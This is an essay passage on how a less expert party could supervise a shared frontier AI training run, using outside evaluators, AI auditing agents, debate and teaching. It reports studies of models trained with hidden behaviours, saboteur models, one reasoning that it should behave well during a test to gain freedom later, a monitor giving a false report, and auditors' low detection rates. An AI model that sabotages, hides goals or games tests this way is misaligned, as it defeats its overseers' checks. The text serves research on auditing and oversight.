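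Outside critics agreed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often chooses which employees the assessors may talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot "much more restrictive" than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the four assessors were good choices but the terms broke the pledge. He quotes Apollo Research explaining that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

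Outsiders often learn which files to ask for by talking to employees. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed that. Whatever the reason, engineers who have read about the dismissals may hesitate to talk to evaluators. An agreement on a joint run could list the subjects that the stronger party's staff may discuss with the weaker party's advisers and forbid punishing them for doing so.

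Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Access and resources were under negotiation by December, but the influence of the findings depended on the companies' goodwill, because the pledges were voluntary.

### Who would take the job, and who would choose them?

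There may not be enough qualified outside experts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a film, *The AI Doc*, puts the number of people working towards artificial general intelligence at more than 20,000 and the number focused on safety at fewer than 200. These are rough figures, and only some of the 200 could audit a large training run. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which used papers from a leading conference in 2022, found that 42% of top researchers worked in the United States and 28% in China. If those were the two rivals, most of the best candidates would live in one of them, and their governments might forbid them to advise the other.

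The weaker party doesn't need many outside experts. METR sent two people to OpenAI in the summer and six to Anthropic in the autumn. A government paying for half of a frontier training run can afford a dozen excellent salaries, and hashed records let it spread the experts' work over months. The harder problem is that METR and Apollo Research already work with the leading American developers. If one of those developers ran the stronger party's side, the weaker party would be hiring its partner's regular evaluators.

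Advisers also think about their next job. Someone who spends two years finding fault with a laboratory may later want to work there, and Krishna and Morgan's result suggests that a second adviser with the same hope adds nothing. Financial interests can influence whole organisations too. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, takes payment from Anthropic and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had urged in an open letter, however, that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

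Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Waiting periods make the shortage worse, because fewer people will accept a job that bars them from the best-paid employers afterwards. The weaker party could pay its advisers through the waiting period. This would cost a lot per person but little compared with the training run.

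Secrecy is a reasonable objection to using outside experts. Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR's team because the evaluators may also work for other companies. In a joint run, the weaker party already has a right to the recipe, so the stronger party risks little by showing it to that party's officials. But an adviser from a third country could take the recipe home after two years. Letting only some of the advisers see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict contract, reduces the risk. This works for the weaker party only if those advisers can explain their reasons to at least a few of its officials. Otherwise, the officials receive only a verdict, like the green light on the plutonium detector.

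These problems affect who should appoint the experts. If the stronger party can refuse anyone, it can exclude the most knowledgeable experts, as Iran did, but if it can refuse nobody, the weaker party could send a spy. Commercial arbitrators often settle similar disputes with a panel in which each side appoints one member and those two choose the third. In a joint run, this would give the weaker party an expert with good reason to speak up, and the third expert could hear the other side's rebuttal and decide. The agreement could also limit refusals to, say, three names on a list of ten, so that each side could keep out the people it most distrusts without excluding everyone who knows where to look.

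## Can AI systems do the auditing for the weaker party?

Human auditors may be scarce, but anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of an AI auditor. The copies are also cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid experienced human researchers $150 an hour, while each of their AI research agents cost about $4 an hour to run. If such agents could also audit a model, the weaker party could buy much of the skill it lacks.

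An auditing agent is an AI system that examines another model, its code or its training records for faults or hidden aims. It usually starts by talking to the model, varying the instructions and the supposed user to see whether the answers change. With more access, it can search the training data for documents that might explain an odd answer. It can also use interpretability tools, which attach rough labels to patterns of numbers inside the model. It then forms a hypothesis, tests it with more questions and writes a report. In an example from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent came to suspect from the internal evidence that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

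Agents can also compare documents with code. Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read each training method's written description alongside its code, and reject the method if the code did anything materially different. A supervisor in a joint training run could use a similar monitor to check the stronger party's code against the agreed recipe.

### Searching for planted faults

Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a secret fault and another team looks for it, so researchers can check the second team's findings against a known answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave four human teams different kinds of access to a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted). Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

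Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic also noted that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for reliable statistics is nearly impossible. An AI agent can replay the same game from scratch as often as researchers want.

Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. The agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. That is still lower than for the human teams, three of which won out of four, although four teams are a tiny sample. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated its win rate. The data search and interpretability tools were key to winning, so a weaker party with a right to all the files would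 have an advantage over an auditor who can only chat with the finished model.

Anthropic built two other agents with narrower jobs. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named, so it is of little use to a party that doesn't know what to look for. In 88% of runs, its test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The other agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a human had to review the many transcripts it produced, so the weaker party would have a lot to read.

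Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent on many more models. They trained 56, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. Two of the behaviours would particularly worry a party to a joint run. One is a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the other is giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and made 16 attempts at each target with each set of tools. With chat alone, it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which has a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of targets and 22.2%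 on the hardest, where no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

The agent often lacked the skill to use the tools it had, much like the weaker party it might be working for. It left one promising tool unused in two thirds of the attempts in which it could have used it. When it read summaries of a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, it mistook the enthusiasm for flattery. In a model that cheated on programming tests, an interpretability tool showed the agent patterns related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

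The scoring was also generous. The agent could list ten guesses, and a second AI system that knew the answer counted the attempt as a success if any of them was right. A weaker party would have to work out which guess, if any, was right without knowing the answer.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the main results don't show how often the agent would flag a model without one. Suppose an agent flagged 58% of tampered runs, and the weaker party initially put the chance of tampering at 10% and would halt the run if its estimate reached one in three. If the agent also flagged 5% of untampered runs, an alarm would raise the party's estimate to 56% and it would halt the run. If the agent flagged 20% of untampered runs, an alarm would raise the estimate to only 24% and the run would continue.

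An experiment at Anthropic did include innocent models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and added two harmless ones. An auditing agent then produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does similar audits before Anthropic releases a model, had two hours to sort the five models using the agent's output, and he sorted all five correctly.

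Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left this out of its final reports on the other two saboteurs, whose average scores were similar to those of the harmless models. Bowman found the evidence by opening the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. In one, the model had written, "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic".

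A novice would hardly need an expert to interpret that sentence. But the harmless models had also produced some alarming transcripts, including a false and misleading report by a model that was supposed to be monitoring another. A novice might have accused all five models after reading these, whereas Bowman looked for further examples, couldn't find clear ones, and put the chance that the harmless ones were saboteurs below 50%.

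### Help for novices or help for experts

None of these experiments shows whether AI narrows the gap between experts and novices, because none of them included novices. To find out, researchers would have to have experts and novices audit the same models, with and without an agent, and compare all four groups.

An agent could even widen the gap between novices and experts. To use invented numbers, it might raise the share of hidden departures that a novice catches from 30% to 40%, and the share that an expert catches from 80% to 95%. A wider gap is plausible because Bowman got much more out of the agent's transcripts than its own summary contained. But the weaker party has more reason to care about its own error rates than about the gap. An agent that made a novice's alarms reliable enough to act on would be useful even if it helped experts more.

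Chen and colleagues came closer to comparing AI agents with experts, although their agents repaired faults instead of finding them. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten known failings, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models. For up to 48 hours, they proposed training methods, tested them on public benchmarks, read each other's results and tried again. For seven of the failings, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose their own methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

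Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning methods were the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which is mildly encouraging for a party without experts. But the agents always had a benchmark score to aim for. The weaker party may not know which fault to measure, and these agents would have nothing to work on until someone specified it.

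### Two AIs and a weak judge

An auditor might find the right answer and still fail to convince anyone. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger systems. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a human or a weaker AI decides between them. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, much as human experts with opposed interests can correct each other.

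Early tests of debate gave mixed results. In 2024 Khan and colleagues used questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton and colleagues (also 2024) tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge could see the same material as the debaters. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The weaker party in a joint run can see the files too, so its position resembles that of the judges in these later tasks, where debate helped less.

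Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with letting the judge hear only from the proposer, debate helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

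In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might supply an input on which a program gives the wrong output, and the judge can work through that input. Judges in the unsuccessful pairings mostly treated the critic's objection as one more opinion, and checked the solution less often when they had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and all the judges were machines, but a novice human supervisor could easily make the same mistake, especially when tired.

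Carro and colleagues tested human judges, recruiting 507 people online and asking non-experts to choose between two statements about scientific and technical subjects such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half started with a false belief about the general subject. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, possibly the false one, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

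The comparison is a reason not to rely on one persuasive auditor. The gain from debate is also modest, since guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Carro and colleagues got a better result, 65.3%, by combining several people's separate answers after a debate and giving more weight to those from people who were more confident. Group discussion of the debate added nothing. A weaker party could copy this with little effort by having several officials read the same debate, write down their answers and vote before they talk. It still wouldn't know how much debate narrows the gap between novices and experts, because there were no expert judges for comparison.

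AI judges are not a reliable substitute for the officials. In the same experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Results also vary by subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that AI judges with human personas reached 78.5% accuracy on claims about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for human judges. AI judges without personas did about as well as the humans.

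The best length for a debate is also unclear. Elasky and colleagues got almost all of the benefit from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. In the training experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra round helped when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. They call this evidence tentative. If the result also holds for people, novices should ask for a reply to the critic even where an expert wouldn't need one.

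All these debates concerned questions with known answers. Two AIs arguing about whether a model has a hidden loyalty might both be guessing.

### When the model is much stronger than its auditor

Both parties would want the shared model to be better than anything that already exists, so any auditor they built beforehand would probably be weaker than the model it examines. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how much this matters. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and an opponent, and gave each a rating like those of chess players:

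chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Each of these ratings describes skill at one particular contest. To see how that skill depends on general ability, Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on AI systems' answers. They then had many models play four games against each other, and fitted lines to see how quickly skill in each role improved with general ability. The table gives their estimates of the overseer's success when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

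| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is arguing for the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks by far the best, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

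Backdoor Code is the game closest to auditing a training run, but its low figure of 10% needs careful interpretation. In the games, even the strongest models didn't do much better than 50% against the weakest inspectors. Stronger models succeeded more often than weaker ones mainly because more of their altered programs worked; their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the inspector. The 10% estimate therefore relies on the fitted lines. The hidden faults were also simpler than real ones, which makes the inspectors' task look easier than it would be in practice.

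The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. In a joint run, a checkpoint that both sides had examined could help audit the next, and it would be closer in ability to the finished model than any outside auditor. But checkpoints from one run share their early training, so a fault from that stage could affect both the auditor and the model it audits.

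### Whose auditor is it?

The stronger party will probably have the better auditing agent and may offer to share it. If the weaker party accepts, it has to judge whether the agent reports everything it finds, which is much the same problem as judging the shared model. The plutonium detector that Norway and Britain designed was at least small enough to take apart, whereas nobody can fully interpret the neural network that an auditing agent runs on. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the same worry about the OpenAI model they relied on.

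The weaker party could plant faults and test whether a borrowed AI agent finds them, as it could with a human adviser. It could also run the agent on its own machines and check the file's hash before the audit to confirm that the agent had not changed since the test. But good test results would be weak evidence that the agent would report a fault its supplier had planted.

In June and early July 2025, two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's leading public models. Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, and improved its tools by using them on OpenAI's models. Neither company had to accept the other's auditor. But both had skilled teams to build the tests and interpret the results, and a weaker party would lack such a team.

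A weaker party that wants independence could build an agent from an open-weight model and run it without the supplier's involvement. It could start with the 56 models, agent and test framework that Sheshadri and colleagues released, or with the open-source version of Anthropic's test-writing agent, and add tests that the stronger party has never seen. It should check who trained the open-weight model, because a model from the stronger party's own companies is less independent than it looks. Using two models from unrelated developers would help, though both might miss some of the same problems.

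The disadvantage is that open-weight models tend to be behind the best closed ones. People often measure this lag by how many months an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's scores on general tests, but that doesn't measure how far behind the weaker party's auditing would be. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent improved a great deal with the right tool, so an older model with good tools might outperform a newer one without them. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that the critic's advantage in recognising wrong solutions predicted whether debate would help, but the judge's general ability didn't.

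Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that a slightly weaker model can do useful work on a stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored two points higher on a general capabilities index. After about 60 hours, the checkpoint scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. But the difference in ability was small, and the checkpoint was not trying to hide anything.

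Auditing skill could also lag further behind than general ability does. The companies that train the best models have run the most audits, and they keep many of their tools and transcripts private. A country could download a model nearly as good as theirs and still need years to learn how to use it as an auditor. It could compare its auditing agent with others by running it on public test models for which they have published results.

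### What a novice can do with the report

A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over. Treutlein and colleagues left this problem to future work, but one of their transcripts shows what it might look like. After receiving an unauthorised order, a saboteur wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test, and that behaving well might earn it more freedom to do damage later. It then refused the order, as a well-behaved model would, so only the written reasoning revealed its motive. Auditors would lose this evidence if a model's written reasoning became less informative, so the parties have good reason to keep checking whether the reasoning still matches what the model does.

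Scores can mislead a novice too. Treutlein and colleagues warn that their agent's scores have no absolute meaning, because they depend on a deliberately provocative set of tests. Even their harmless models scored worse than the publicly released version of Claude. To interpret a score of 3 out of 10 for the shared model, a weaker party would need to see how other models, known to be harmless and trained to a similar stage, scored on the same tests.

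The weaker party should therefore ask for findings that it can check. An agent might report, for example, that the model gives worse technical advice to users from one of the two countries. It could attach 50 pairs of questions that differ only in the user's nationality, and the hash of the checkpoint it tested. An official could put the questions to the same checkpoint and compare the answers. The weaker party could then show the result to a third country without asking anyone to trust its agent. It would still need an engineer to judge whether the difference had an innocent cause, but that is a much smaller task than examining the whole model.

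A clean report gives the weaker party no example of a fault to check. Its value depends on the share of faults the auditor catches, which the weaker party can estimate only from tests on planted faults. If an agent catches 58% of tampered runs and wrongly accuses 5% of honest ones, a clean report lowers the estimated chance of tampering from 10% to about 5%. If it catches only 22%, as in Sheshadri and colleagues' hardest group, the chance falls only to about 8%. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because the researchers instilled each planted behaviour through short, narrow extra training, which can leave clearer traces inside the model.

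## Can the stronger party teach the weaker one enough, and would it?

An AI auditor's report is more useful to an official who can interpret it, and the people best able to teach that skill probably work for the stronger party. Capacity transfer means giving the weaker party training, staff exchanges, tools or computing power so that it can supervise for itself. The weaker party would then have its own experts, who would remain after the outside advisers' contracts ended. But the stronger party might not want to teach a rival well.

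### What the stronger party could offer

Courses are cheap because a few lecturers can teach hundreds of officials how a loss curve normally behaves, how to hash a checkpoint or how a backdoor works. Secondments cost more because the weaker party's engineers join the stronger party's teams for a year or two, but those engineers are present when a run goes wrong and can ask why somebody chose one repair over another. Shared tools save time, but trainees who only learn to use them still depend on whoever wrote them. They would learn more by rebuilding a small tool themselves, as Norway did with its copy of the plutonium detector.

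Practice runs probably teach the most. Trainees could look for faults planted in small models, like the models for testing advisers, and then see the answers, which they would rarely get in real supervision. The exercises don't have to be elaborate, since King's College London staged its warhead exercises with students.

The trainees wouldn't have to become experts to be useful. The novice in the earlier example caught 30% of hidden departures and raised false alarms on 20% of honest runs. Suppose practice changes those figures to 60% and 10%. In a thousand runs, 100 of them with a hidden departure, the trainee would raise 150 alarms, 60 of them correct. An alarm would then raise the weaker party's estimate of the chance of a hidden departure from 10% to 40%, enough to halt the run if its threshold is one in three.

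Practice also takes computing power. The stronger party could supply chips, or it could lend time on machines that both sides monitor. Lending time gives the weaker party the same practice without equipping it to train a competing model alone.

### Skills that nobody has written down

Some of what an expert knows can't be taught in a course. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that building a nuclear bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words. Their everyday example, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), is riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches a child by handing over a list of instructions.

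They drew part of their evidence from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought that once there was enough plutonium, assembling a bomb would be easy. The first plan for the laboratory, in 1942, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to the version of the article in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The staff had expected to buy a gun from the military that could fire two pieces of bomb material together, but no suitable gun existed, so they had to design most of it themselves. They also had to learn how to purify and shape uranium, which led them to design crucibles and furnaces.

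Some of these difficulties came from missing facts rather than a lack of tacit knowledge. In 1944 the laboratory had to abandon its plutonium gun after discovering that plutonium from reactors contained too much plutonium-240, which anyone can now read in a book.

The interviews are better evidence of skill that books don't contain. MacKenzie and Spinardi spoke to nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

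The spread of the atomic bomb is weaker evidence for the same point. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Part of the Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing tacit knowledge can't explain all four years.

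Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts an American experiment with a more encouraging result for learners. The Livermore weapons laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design and asked them to design a bomb from unclassified information. When they wanted to test something, they described the test in writing, and an intermediary passed it to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result. The three produced a design, though not a working bomb, with the help of written feedback from experts they never met. A trainee would get roughly the same kind of feedback from practice runs with sealed answers.

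MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that newcomers can bring relevant skills from related work, such as civilian nuclear power. An engineer who has trained smaller models would likewise start well ahead of a complete beginner. AI trainees can also test their judgement more easily than bomb designers, who relied on rare and expensive nuclear tests. A trainee could spoil ten small models and study the logs in a single day. But some problems appear only in runs on thousands of chips, and few people get to practise on those.

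There is no good public measure of how long a capable engineer needs to learn frontier training. The Huawei inspectors in Banbury had full access to the source code, and their centre took less than a decade to earn its "world class" rating. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and by 2015 a team there had introduced deep residual networks, a major advance in training neural networks (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). These are whole institutions, and a gifted individual could surely learn faster, but neither case suggests that a few months of courses before a joint training run would be enough.

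### The risk of teaching a rival

An honest stronger party has a good reason to teach the weaker one, because a competent supervisor halts fewer runs by mistake and can clear the engineers of suspicion. But the skills needed to judge a training run overlap with those needed to carry one out, so a well-taught partner might leave the deal and build its own model.

The lessons the weaker party most needs are also the ones that would help it compete. Suppose the stronger party teaches the novice only how to hunt for sabotage, so that the novice catches 80% of hidden departures but still raises false alarms on 20% of honest runs. An alarm would raise suspicion to only 31%, and the run would continue. If it instead teaches only what ordinary trouble looks like, the novice still catches just 30% of departures but raises false alarms on 5% of honest runs. An alarm would then raise suspicion to 40%,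 and the run would stop. Knowing what ordinary trouble looks like makes the novice's alarms more believable, but it is also much of what makes someone good at training large models.

A novice with only those lessons would still miss 70% of departures, so the weaker party needs both kinds. A dishonest stronger party could teach a long and excellent course that leaves out the one fault it plans to use, and the students might still rate the course highly. Planted-fault tests from a third party would expose only some of the gaps.

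Bucknall and colleagues warn more generally that cooperation on AI safety could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or let a partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in something the two sides build together. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to shape the model, can make a model safer, but it also makes it perform better. The weaker party can hardly do without this technique, because it is part of post-training, the stage where the parties would settle whom the model obeys.

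### What nuclear assistance led to

Governments have faced a similar dilemma since 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a policy of helping other countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether such help also spread weapons, using data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. He found that states that received help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help seemed innocuous, such as training nuclear scientists. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

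In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance, which earlier studies had ignored. They found that help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes from uranium mining to spent fuel, also made states more likely to seek weapons.

These are correlations across countries, and a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it, because nobody can measure a government's secret intentions. Suppliers may not have screened out the risky cases. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found very little support for the idea that concern about proliferation explained which suppliers helped which countries.

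Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to his conclusions in *Correspondence*. Kroenig's own research had emphasised a narrower class of sensitive help, such as enrichment technology and bomb designs. If most of the danger lies there, a supplier can share a good deal as long as it withholds that kind of help.

Hymans (2011) went further and argued that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. Something similar could happen in AI if engineers who train abroad get better offers there and leave their government with fewer engineers than before. In a joint run, this would limit what the weaker party could build on its own, but it would also take away the people it needs to supervise the run.

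Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that energy programmes add to a state's technical capacity but argues that they also create political obstacles to proliferation. An energy programme attracts outside attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and it gives the state more to lose from sanctions. Miller attributes these obstacles largely to people who feared proliferation and acted to prevent it. This is consistent with Fuhrmann's result, because help can make proliferation considerably more likely and still leave it rare.

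The nuclear record gives the stronger party in a joint run reason to expect that some of its teaching will end up in a competitor's laboratory, and to watch for that rather than hope the lessons are harmless. Control of bomb material has historically been the main barrier to new nuclear states. Control of chips might be a similar barrier in AI, though chips are much easier to buy than plutonium. The nuclear studies counted weapons programmes, so they don't show how much better the recipients became at inspection.

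### Skills that separate from building

The organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has shared analysis skills widely with much less worry. Its sensors around the world record shocks in the ground, sea and air, and detect radioactive traces. Its data centre in Vienna processes the recordings and distributes the raw data and its analysis, but it leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

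Many governments have set up national data centres for this purpose. The organisation runs courses for their staff, gives them free software, and helps some with equipment. The centres also practise together on invented suspicious events. A small country can therefore check the organisation's analysis against the original recordings, although it may be using the organisation's software to do so.

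The organisation can teach all this because learning to tell an explosion from an earthquake doesn't help anyone make a bomb. Many countries also already had seismologists. Los Alamos has taught IAEA inspectors to measure nuclear material without teaching them weapons design.

In AI, the closest equivalents are the checks that compare records, such as hashing a checkpoint, drawing segments at random and refereeing a dispute. These are useful for supervision but would do little for someone who wants to train a better model, so the stronger party could teach them to anyone. Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks in four areas of AI safety research and reached a compatible conclusion, that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols might suit rivals particularly well. They did not try to measure the benefits, so an area can do well on their comparison without helping a novice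 much.

They also cite a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Designing tests for hidden loyalties falls in between. It depends more on thinking like a saboteur than on knowing how to keep a large run stable, so the stronger party might teach it without revealing much of its training recipe. But the weaker party could use the same lessons to hide a loyalty of its own. Tests of whether a model helps with biological or nuclear weapons are worse candidates for teaching, since a good test may contain sensitive information. Diagnosing the night-time loss spike is the worst candidate, because a full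 explanation would teach the weaker party about frontier training.

### Letting everyone see the research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which takes nearly the opposite approach to a careful list of safe lessons. It recommends that the United States and China regulate frontier AI together and delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The plan deals with the same distrust, although many companies would keep training models instead of the two countries sharing one training run.

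Its central mechanism is "total research transparency". According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, this roughly means that everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment a researcher can run. The models' weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers, as would customer data.

METR, where the post's author works, had recently investigated four AI companies without total transparency. It had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a particular risk, and it could not ask open-ended ones such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. A less expert state would be even worse at writing such questions, but with total transparency it could wait for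 someone else to find the problems.

Researchers at competing companies would probably do so. They have the expertise and would enjoy embarrassing a rival, so they resemble the informants with opposed interests who can keep a naive listener from being misled. The post also argues that secret loyalties would be much harder to insert with so many people watching. In a joint run, the weaker party already has the files. It would gain scrutiny from everyone else, a chance to run its own experiments, and other laboratories' records to compare with its partner's.

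Yet the less expert state could see all the research and still not understand it. Everyone could read the DES tables in the 1970s, but more than a decade passed before outsiders worked out what they were for. Total transparency would also reveal only what researchers write down or do on a computer, not an engineer's feeling that a loss curve looks wrong. And more material takes more people to read it. The plan depends on what Planned Obsolescence calls "technically informed outsiders", and when they disagree about a subtle fault, the less expert state must again choose which experts to believe.

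Companies would also lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China, as the post concedes. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares total transparency with a filtered version, in which companies could redact some of the research. Filtering would protect some secrets, but the public debate would be only as well informed as the redactions allowed. Redactions would hurt a novice most, because it takes some expertise to notice that important information is missing.

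Critics of the plan worry that openness would spread more efficient ways of training dangerous AI. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed restricting such knowledge to researchers with security clearance and keeping Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Exchanging staff this way would probably teach the weaker party more than publication would, because people learn tacit skills by working together. Another commenter objected that both governments would then know about any highly efficient method and could secretly use it. A joint run with seconded staff would have the same weakness.

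### Slow lessons and fast research

Teaching takes years, while AI methods can change within months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trainee can learn the whole craft of frontier training in two years if it stands still, at a steady 1/24 of it each month. If part of the craft goes out of date as the trainee learns, then

share known next month = share known now × (1 − share going out of date) + 1/24

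If 3% of the craft goes out of date each month, or about 30% a year, the trainee needs three and a half years to learn it instead of two. If 6% goes out of date each month, or about half in a year, the trainee knows at most 69% of it, however long the course lasts. People learn faster as they gain experience, so real trainees should do better than this. But a programme that would work well in a slow-moving field can still fail completely when the field moves fast.

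Some skills stay useful longer than others. Comparing hashes works the same way for any model design, and the statistics of random sampling won't change. But a sense of which loss spikes are normal may be out of date after the next change in model design. It therefore makes sense to teach the lasting skills years before any run, and the others once the parties know which methods they will use.

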